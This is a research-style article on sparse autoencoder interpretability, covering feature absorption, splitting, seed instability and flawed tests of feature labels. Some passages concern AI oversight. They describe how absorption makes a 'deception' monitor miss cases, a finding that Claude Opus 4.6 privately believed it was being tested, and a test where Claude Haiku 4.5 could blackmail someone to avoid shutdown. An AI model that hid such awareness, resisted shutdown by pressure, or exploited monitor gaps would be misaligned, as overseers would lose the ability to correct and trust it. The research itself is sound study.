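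Random networks may be especially likely to score high when the data is language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that any given word or topic is naturally rare in text, so even a random network receives it as a sparse signal. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way. A language model's high score should therefore be compared with a random network's before it is treated as evidence of learning.

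Token distribution entropy rose with depth only in the trained models, a difference that the scores did not reflect. Entropy was generally lower in the random models, which suggests that the random models' features mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Training seems to produce more complex features even where it adds little to the average score, but high entropy is not evidence that those features are monosemantic.

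### Why a higher score in a larger model is weak evidence

Feature scores rose with model size even in Heap and colleagues' randomised models, which had learned no concepts. Something other than learning can therefore produce the rise, so a large model's higher scores don't by themselves show that it has learned cleaner concepts than a small one.

The width of the autoencoders is a likely cause. Heap and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the model's activation vector. That vector has 512 entries in the smallest model they studied and 4,096 in the largest, so the widths were:

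- 64 × 512 = 32,768 features for the smallest model
- 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 features for the largest

With 32 features active on each token in both cases, the average feature fires on one in 1,024 tokens in the smallest model and one in 8,192 in the largest. A feature that fires an eighth as often can be much narrower, and a narrow feature is usually easier to describe. Heap and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they call it speculation. They varied the width for the 160-million-parameter model and found that trained and random versions still had similar scores, but that check does not show how much of the trend across the family comes from width and how much from model size.

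An average score can also rise without any improvement in the abstract features. In an invented example, 60% of a small model's features fire on single words and score 0.95, while the other 40% are abstract and score 0.70. The average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. If single-word features make up 80% in a larger model and both kinds score the same, the average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The larger model's average is higher because a smaller share of its features are abstract. A published average can't rule this out unless researchers also report scores for features of similar abstraction.

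The narrowing gap doesn't prove that learning makes no difference in large models. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so two sets of features may get similar scores near the top of the scale even if one set is much better. Heap and colleagues argue that average scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find any. Their experiments cover only one family of models, Pythia, and one explainer. Pythia dates from 2023, and even its largest model is far less capable than many current models of similar size, so the experiments test the effect of size more than the effect of capability.

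### What differs between studies

The first obstacle to finding a trend across studies of different models is that researchers have built and judged their autoencoders in very different ways. In a recent example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models from Alibaba.

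| | Templeton and colleagues | Heap and colleagues | He, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Undisclosed | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion |
| Width | 1, 4 and 34 million | About 33,000 to 262,000 | 16,000 and 65,000 for the smallest model |
| Active features per token | Fewer than 300 on average | 32 | Targets of 80 and 160 for the smallest model |
| Layers | The middle one | Every layer in small models, every fourth in the largest | Every layer in the two smaller models, the first nine in the largest |
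| Text | A mixture close to the model's own training data | General web text | Educational web pages |
| Main measures | Predictions and ratings by Claude 3 Opus | Fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B | Reconstruction and effect on the model's loss |

Each of these differences could change how interpretable the features seem. A wider autoencoder can use narrower features, as in the Pythia example, but greater width may also have disadvantages. He, Wang and colleagues found that reconstructions of attention outputs preserved the Qwen model's performance less consistently across layers when the autoencoder had 65,000 features instead of 16,000. They suspect that stable features had broken up into finer and less consistent ones.

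Depth is just as hard to match. In the smallest Qwen3 model, autoencoders on the residual stream preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and then gradually improved. Comparing layer 3 of one model with layer 20 of another would mix this pattern with any effect of capability. The release also has no autoencoders for the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, so middle layers can't be compared across all three sizes.

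The text used to train an autoencoder affects which features it can learn. The Qwen3 models in this release are tuned to follow instructions, but He, Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoders on educational web pages, where flattery and evasive answers are presumably less common than in conversation. If such an autoencoder lacked a clean feature for sycophancy, the cause might be the training text rather than the model.

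Finally, researchers tend to replace their explainer when a better language model comes out. Templeton and colleagues used the same scoring procedure as in the one-layer study but with Claude 3 Opus, and remarked that newer models could rate text more accurately. Better scores in 2024 than in 2023 could therefore be due to the explainer, the features or both. The problem is worse when a model describes its own features. Descriptions from Meng and colleagues' trained explainer matched existing ones more often in a 27-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one, but the larger model may just be better at writing descriptions.

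He, Wang and colleagues do not resolve the question because they mainly measure reconstruction: the fraction of the variance that the autoencoder explains, and how much worse the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. An autoencoder could do well on both measures even if each of its features had several meanings. They do cite the Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope releases as evidence that interpretable features appear consistently across model families. This suggests that the method works on many models, but it does not compare weaker models with stronger ones.

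There seems to be no published study that varies a model's capability, keeps the autoencoder, relative depth, text and explainer the same, and scores abstract features separately, though there may be one among the many recent releases. More of the materials for such a study are becoming available. Besides the Qwen3 autoencoders, they include Qwen-Scope, which covers the same family of models, and Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's successor to its Gemma 2 autoencoders.

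Lin and colleagues' nonlocality results cover models of several sizes, but they don't answer this question, because nonlocality does not measure how many meanings a feature has.

### Research on newer models

By December 2026, Claude 3 Sonnet was more than two and a half years old, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers had changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main aim was once to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

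Lindsey gives practical reasons for this. The company increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehave, and the models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team therefore has a greater need to read abstract concepts directly from a model's activations, even as it has moved away from cataloguing every component. This change of priorities makes a systematic study of features in the newest Claude models less likely, but it isn't evidence that abstract features are polysemantic.

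Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar decision a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team can measure progress directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to improve "some pretty mediocre metrics", and had not learned much in the first half of the year about whether the technique was useful. This account, from people who had worked closely with average scores, supports the concern about them.

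Some work on newer models does not use features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with independent methods.

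The concept of being tested is as abstract as deception, so this is evidence that a recent model represents such concepts in a form that people can partly read. It doesn't show that any single feature stands for them, because the method writes a new description for each activation vector and has no fixed unit whose meaning could stay the same across texts. The independent checks matter because training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the vector, not directly for being true.

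Research on features has continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson of Anthropic's Fellows programme described a sparse autoencoder that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. Tigges and colleagues studied a recent open model in detail, but they looked at its neurons rather than features.

The closest thing to a test of abstract features in a newer Claude model is a preliminary report by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the outputs of a model's MLPs instead of the activations at one point. In Claude Haiku 4.5, they found several features related to desperation. Two of these activated most strongly on similar text and raised the probability of similar words, but they influenced different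 later features. One led to features about describing a willingness to act, and the other to features about acting on it. Only the second feature changed the model's behaviour in a test scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

A person who read only the examples would probably have labeled both features "desperation". Each might still have a single meaning, but at least one of those meanings would be narrower than the label. The researchers also collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify the one that affected the answer to a given prompt. They scored its rankings from 0, when it always put the right feature first, to 1, when it always put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. With only the strongest examples, even this very capable model scored 0.457, little better than chance. With information about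 the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences, it improved to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

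## What happens to abstract features as the autoencoder gets larger?

A wider autoencoder adds new features, but it also often replaces a narrower one's broad feature with several specific ones. The same model can therefore seem to have a feature for mathematics at one width and none at another. The researcher chooses the width, so an abstract feature may be missing because of that choice rather than because the model lacks it.

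### Feature splitting

A feature that fires on all mathematical text in a narrow autoencoder might be replaced in a wider one by separate features for algebra, geometry and other branches. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an example in their one-layer model, where a single base64 feature became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Sparsity explains why a general feature can disappear as the autoencoder gets larger. Suppose the activation vector is **m** + **a** on text about algebra and **m** + **g** on text about geometry, where **m** is common to all mathematics. If the autoencoder has room for only one of these features, **m** is a good choice because it helps reconstruct the activations on every mathematical text. With more room, it can learn one feature for **m** + **a** and another for **m** + **g**. It then needs only one active feature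 to reconstruct the activation on an algebra text, whereas separate "math" and "algebra" features would take two. Once every branch of mathematics has its own feature, the "math" feature is redundant. The direction **m** is still part of each specific feature, but no single feature fires on all mathematics.

Some splits do little harm because the pieces are easy to recombine. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that fire on tokens starting with "L", one for capitals and one for lowercase. Combining the pieces of "deception" would be much harder, because nobody has a full list of them.

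The pressure towards specific features has a limit, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out for a simplified case. Suppose *k* kinds of fruit are present at once, each kind differs from "fruit" in general by a vector of length α, and every active feature costs λ. Separate features rebuild the activations exactly, at a cost of λ*k*. A single "fruit" feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²*k*, so it is cheaper when

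λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the broad feature wins if λ is above 0.375. With only one fruit, the specific feature always wins. A general feature is therefore most vulnerable when its subtypes rarely occur together. Zhang and colleagues say "absorption" when the broad feature wins, but Chanin and colleagues had introduced the term for a different effect, in which the broad feature loses some of its cases to specific ones.

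### Why training favours absorption

In absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing on cases that a narrower feature now covers. Chanin and colleagues' main example is a feature that fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", which has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let **p** be the direction for the parent concept, "starts with S", and **c** the direction for the child, "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The word "short" always starts with "S", so whenever the child is present the parent is too, and the activation vector is **p** + **c**. The autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

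- **Two features.** Their directions are **p** and **c**, and each has an activation of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
- **One merged feature.** Its direction is (**p** + **c**)/√2, which has length 1, and its activation is √2. The reconstruction is √2 × (**p** + **c**)/√2 = **p** + **c**, and the penalty is √2, or about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are exact, so the merged feature has the lower loss. The parent feature is still useful for other words that start with "S", where the activation vector contains **p** without **c**. The lowest-loss solution is to keep the parent feature but stop it from activating on "short". Encoder weights of **p** − **c** do this, because they give 1 when only the parent is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when the child is also present.

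Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the merged feature takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the parent's activation drops to 1 − δ and the total penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result for a penalty that ignores the length of the directions and falls from 2 to 1. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, but merging still helps them because it frees one of the *k* places for another feature.

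Width matters because a general feature can be absorbed into a specific one, such as a feature for "short", only if the autoencoder has that specific feature. Each specific feature that a larger autoencoder adds may therefore create another set of inputs on which the general feature fails to fire when it should.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial data containing four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all of them. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature did not fire when the child was present. Absorption was partial in less tidy data. If the parent's strength varied slightly, its feature typically fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the child was present. If the child appeared alone in 5% of cases, the parent's feature fired at 0.67. A detector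 that ignores weak activations could also miss partly absorbed cases.

### A broad feature as a detector

Suppose a wide autoencoder has a "deception" feature and separate features for phishing emails and false alibis. Of 100 deceptive passages, 30 are phishing emails and 20 are false alibis. If absorption is complete, the "deception" feature fires only on the other 50. Its sensitivity is then 50%, but its specificity could still be 100%, in which case every example that activates it would fit the label. Someone who monitored a model with this feature alone would miss all the phishing emails and false alibis.

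These gaps are hard to predict because they depend on which narrower features the autoencoder happened to learn. They also affect features for broad categories more than features like the Golden Gate Bridge one, which is abstract because it covers many languages and images. A broad category has far more possible narrower features than a single bridge does.

The model itself may still represent the parent concept normally. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly, to identify the first letter of a token. No autoencoder they tested on Gemma-2-2B had single features that matched the probes. Features in the sparsest autoencoders tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, while those in the least sparse tended to have low specificity and high sensitivity.

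### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues used first letters because they could label every token correctly. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the feature or group of features that best identifies each letter.
2. Look for tokens on which the probe is right but all of those features are silent.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's ability to name the letter.
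4. Count an absorption if one feature contributes far more than any other and its direction is slightly aligned with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

The "short" feature illustrates the last two steps. It aligned with the probe for "S" only about a fifth as strongly as the main feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for "S", but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe.

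They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from the Gemma Scope collection and some of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. They think their method undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature fires weakly. Absorption may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider autoencoders.

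Starting with "S" is a broad category, but it is based on spelling, so these rates may not carry over to concepts based on meaning, such as deception. One example closer to ordinary meaning comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025). In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained autoencoders of different widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In the autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Absorption can therefore affect a concept based on meaning, but this example doesn't show how often it does.

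### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to train several autoencoders inside one another, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name. Their main version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full set. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five groups:

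L = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖²

Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. The main experiments control sparsity with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one. On the word "short", if the parent fires, the first group can reconstruct **p**, leaving an error of ‖**c**‖² = 1. If the parent does not fire, the error is ‖**p** + **c**‖² = 2. Absorption would reduce the penalty used earlier by (2 − 1.41)λ = 0.59λ, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7.

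The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token.

| | Standard BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

The Matryoshka autoencoder was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Most of its scores held steady or improved as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs' scores often got worse. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka version with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a feature for female words that still fired on the name.

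Matryoshka training gives no protection when parent and child features fall in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes both or neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that the method does not fully solve these problems. The researcher still has to choose the group sizes, which influence how general a feature must be to enter the first group.

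Other remedies change the loss more directly. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages features to be consistent across samples. This cut the absorption rate on Gemma-2-2B from 0.199 to 0.059. A penalty that pushes features' directions towards right angles reduced it almost as much, to 0.061. The average interpretability score stayed at 0.9196 with this second penalty, even though absorption fell by more than two-thirds. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that broad features fire in all the cases they should.

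### Features made of other features

Researchers once hoped that a wide enough autoencoder would find the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. They tested completeness by moving features from a wider autoencoder into a narrower one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the narrower autoencoder was incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, and worked only as replacements for existing features.

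Some of the replacement features each resembled several features from the smaller autoencoder. For example, a small autoencoder might learn a feature for each of three colours and three shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one. As in absorption, fewer features are active, but here neither concept implies the other.

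Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts often resembled features from narrower autoencoders. "Einstein" has a clear meaning, so a feature can be monosemantic without being a basic unit. The more abstract concept "scientist" might exist in a wide autoencoder only as a component shared by many features for particular people, in which case searching the feature labels would not find it.

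Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. The absence of an abstract feature at one width is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Different features from different random seeds

Even at a fixed width, the features depend on the seed, the number that determines the autoencoder's random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and matched up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, where each had about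 33,000, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. On Pythia, wider autoencoders shared a smaller fraction.

Features shared across seeds had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest match under another seed fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. A good description therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature.

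Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, using a looser rule that compares only directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

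The stable features tended to be more abstract. Among features with good descriptions, the word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of descriptions of stable features and 4.1% of those of unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11.3% and 38.9%, respectively. Typical stable features fired on reflexive pronouns or words for uncertainty, while typical unstable ones fired on fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word. This is encouraging for abstract features, but reflexive pronouns are much less abstract than deception, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

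Width had mixed effects in a wider set of experiments:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

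The stable share fell in seven of the nine model and layer combinations tested, including these last three, but the size of the change varied widely.

Together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another, although the individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features were stable, even though many still had high-scoring descriptions. Stability can therefore distinguish trained from random models where the scores that Heap and colleagues studied may not.

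Features settle slowly as training data increases. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million with the same seed. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token version rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the full version's with far less data, so good reconstruction does not imply that the features have settled. More data also did not consistently reduce absorption.

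Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that the features with the largest effects could be the least reproducible. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they switched each one off. In five models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features reappeared when the autoencoder was trained with another random seed, compared with 47–63% of all features. A few extremely large activations caused this by putting most of the variance along a single direction, which each run rebuilt from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 reappeared, but the figure for all features was still only 44–68%. The correction helps researchers who select features by their effects, but it leaves most of the dependence on the seed unexplained.

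### Whether such a feature belongs to the model

If a "deception" feature appeared in three runs out of ten, it could still correspond to something real in the model. A model may represent more concepts than the autoencoder has features, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the London boroughs, so each run may find a different selection. Alternatively, the other seven runs might cover the same texts with separate features for lying, concealment and false promises. The model would then hold information about deception, but the autoencoder would have grouped it into one feature.

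A linear probe for deception doesn't depend on any autoencoder, so it could help show whether the information is present. Comparing what each run's features cover together could show whether the other seven runs had divided the same region differently. Neither test would establish that the model treats deception as a single concept, because that would require evidence that later layers use the direction as a whole.

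Even a feature that reappears in every run may not be one of the model's own concepts, because all the runs minimise the same loss. If the loss favours a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short", that feature could reappear every time with the same exception. Changing the loss can also make runs agree more without any change in the model. Delisle and Tan raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9% by adding a penalty on the size of activations, the same kind of penalty that encourages absorption. A feature that reappears when the seed, width and loss all change is therefore a much better candidate for one of the model's own concepts than a feature that reappears when only the seed changes.

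## Why can inputs that resemble a feature's examples fail to test its meaning?

Researchers usually get a feature's label from text on which it fires strongly, then test the label on more text of the same kind. If the original examples have two things in common, such as a concept and a phrase that people often use with it, the new ones probably will too. The label can then pass the test whichever of the two the feature responds to.

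### Two labels that make the same predictions

Suppose a feature fires on worked solutions to math problems, and many of the solutions begin with a phrase such as "let's break this down". The feature might be responding to the reasoning or to the phrase. The phrase is a cue, meaning a word, phrase or format that usually accompanies a concept but isn't the concept itself. Ma and colleagues point out that written-out reasoning differs from direct answers in wording and style as well as in reasoning, so a feature that fires more on one than the other could be responding to the reasoning or to the way it is written.

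A look-alike input is a test text that someone has chosen or written to resemble a feature's activating examples. Here it would be another worked solution with a similar opening. Both labels predict that the feature will fire on it, so the result can't favour either. In terms of probability:

odds of "reasoning" after the test = odds before × P(result if "reasoning" is right) / P(result if "phrase" is right)

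If the feature has a 95% chance of firing under either label, the fraction is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the odds stay the same however many look-alikes are tested. A better test is "Let's break this down: two eggs, a cup of flour and some milk", which has the phrase but no reasoning. If the chance of firing is 2% under "reasoning" and 95% under "phrase", a single firing multiplies the odds in favour of "phrase" by 47.5.

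### A test with four groups

The table gives invented figures for a feature whose firing depends mostly on the phrase. The four groups of texts are the same size. A label is right about a text if it correctly predicts whether the feature fires on it.

| Text | Feature fires | "Reasoning" is right | "Phrase" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with the phrase | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The phrase without reasoning | 90% | 10% | 90% |
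| Reasoning without the phrase | 8% | 8% | 92% |
| Neither | 2% | 98% | 98% |

The labels "reasoning" and "phrase" are each right 96.5% of the time if the test includes only reasoning with the phrase and text with neither. When the test also includes reasoning without the phrase and the phrase without reasoning, "phrase" is right about 94% of the time, but "reasoning" is right only about 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The feature's specificity for reasoning falls from 98% to 53%, and its sensitivity from 95% to 52%.

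These averages depend on the groups being equal in size, which they are not in ordinary text. The separate rates of 90% and 8% are more informative. Measuring the groups separately could also support a different label. If the feature fired on 95% of texts with both the phrase and reasoning, but on only 10% of those with the phrase alone and 8% of those with reasoning alone, it would be responding to the combination. "Reasoning that opens with a stock phrase" would then be a better label than one that named only the phrase or only the reasoning.

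Templeton and colleagues tested their code error feature on two inputs they chose by hand: a misspelling in English, and `1 / 0`, which is a code error with no misspelling. The results ruled out the label "misspellings". Testing more misspelled variables could not have ruled it out, because a misspelled variable is both a misspelling and a code error.

Inputs that resemble a feature's strongest examples can fail to reveal what activates it, as with one feature that Paulo and colleagues examined. From those examples, the explainer described the feature as firing on the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, whether in physical barriers, chemistry or data processing. This would suggest an abstract feature with one meaning. When the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, the description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy.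 Predictions of which passages activate the feature were right 93% of the time with the new description, against 74% with the first. The feature seems to depend at least partly on the letters "buff". Nearly any passage about buffers contains those letters, so more examples like the strongest ones would not have revealed this.

Showing the explainer more varied examples doesn't always help. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a description about food and leftovers that was right 89% of the time. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description that did little better than chance, about words near prepositions and articles.

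### Writing new text from the examples

Tian and colleagues designed their sensitivity test to work without a label. If a feature doesn't fire on text written from a description, either the feature or the description could be at fault, and they wanted to measure only the feature. Their test has three steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 excerpts on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation. Each excerpt includes the ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
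2. Give GPT-4.1-mini the excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Count the share of new texts on which the feature fires.

They started with 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features with fewer than 15 excerpts, and features that fired on less than 90% of their own excerpts once the surrounding text was removed. This left 2,061 features, of which 1,347 had high interpretability scores. Of those 1,347, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Eight did not fire on any of the new texts, although three of these may have failed because the texts began with the words meant to activate the feature.

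With only ten texts per feature, each score is rough. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts in the long run would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may fire on such texts more often than their scores suggest. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores, because the same feature would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries.

Poor imitation can't explain most of the cases in which a generated text failed to activate a feature. The researchers had people compare 102 texts with the features' real examples without knowing where each text came from. The people rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, and only one seemed unrelated. They gave the "indistinguishable" rating to 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

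Tian and colleagues also compared autoencoders of different widths. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of autoencoder in a second collection. One of these types, Matryoshka, reduces feature absorption, so absorption may not be the only cause.

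A low score on this test means that the feature does not reliably activate on text that people can't tell apart from its examples. Either it fires unreliably in general, or it follows some narrower pattern that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed, and reading only the examples would not reveal this.

A high score reveals much less about what the feature means. Tian and colleagues compare their test to having a perfect explanation, "one precise enough to generate indistinguishable examples but nothing broader". To ensure this, they prompt the generator to preserve every trait the examples consistently share and not to introduce new kinds of variation. If all 15 excerpts contain reasoning and the phrase "let's break this down", a generator that follows the instructions will put both in every new text. The invented feature in the four-group table would score about 0.95, although it fires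 on only 8% of reasoning without the phrase.

In 3.1% of pairs, a generated text and a real example shared a run of at least five tokens ending where the feature should fire, compared with 3.7% of pairs of real examples. This rules out large-scale copying, but two otherwise different passages could still share a one-word cue such as "therefore".

The test may also be least informative about the features that are hardest to label, because it excludes features that don't fire on shortened excerpts. These excerpts have only about 21 tokens, so the filter may have removed abstract features that depend on longer contexts, such as the hedging feature. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features. It also removed a larger share of features in wider autoencoders, from 51% at 65,000 features to 79% at a million.

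### Searching for the concept instead

In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) searched ordinary text for a feature's concept instead of imitating the feature's examples. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to a concept, then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the snippets rated at least 9. With this method, the language model only has to recognise the concept, without having to think up all its forms or produce them in realistic proportions.

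They tried it on the four Claude 3 Sonnet features whose specificity Templeton and colleagues had measured. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the snippets about their concepts. For example, the brain sciences feature missed a passage about why nerve fibres fail to regrow through scar tissue, the transit feature missed a discussion of city traffic and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

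All three features had closely matched their labels at strong activations. Nobody could have predicted these misses from the examples, because they include only inputs where a feature fires.

The misses don't show whether the features or the labels are wrong. The transit feature doesn't fire on tunnel-boring machines, which counts against the label "transit infrastructure" but fits the narrower label "a crossing that traffic has to squeeze through". Several features might also cover a topic together. Turner and colleagues found one that tends to fire close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature doesn't, but they could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. Without a label, a test has to stay close to the feature's known examples, and any label used to go further may be wrong.

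Searching by concept also becomes unreliable when the concept is rare, unless the ratings are very accurate. Suppose one snippet in 1,000 involves deception and the rater correctly judges 99% of snippets both with and without deception. Of 160,000 snippets, the rater would correctly flag about 158 and wrongly flag about 1,598. A perfect deception feature would fire on only 158 of the flagged snippets, so its sensitivity would seem to be 9%. Turner and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the highest ratings and checking some by hand.

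### Held-out text and easy negatives

Scoring a description on text the explainer was not given prevents the description from scoring well just because it fits the examples the explainer was given. But the held-out text normally comes from the same corpus, where a concept and its cue occur together about as often as in those examples, so the test cannot tell whether the feature responds to the concept or the cue.

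Suppose a held-out sample of 1,000 passages contains 50 with both reasoning and the phrase, 2 with only the phrase, 3 with only reasoning and 945 with neither. At the firing rates in the four-group table, the label "reasoning" would correctly predict whether the feature fires for 974 passages, and "phrase" would do so for 978. The wrong label, "reasoning", scores 97.4%, only 0.4 points below the right one, because the two labels make different predictions for only five passages.

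Randomly chosen negatives, the texts on which the feature doesn't fire, cause a similar problem. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage is unlikely to have anything in common with a feature's examples. Paulo and colleagues note that such negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular context. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" only when it means a financial institution. Distinguishing this from a feature for the word itself would require negatives that use "bank" to mean a riverbank, which a random sample probably wouldn't include. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder negatives from text that activates features with similar directions.

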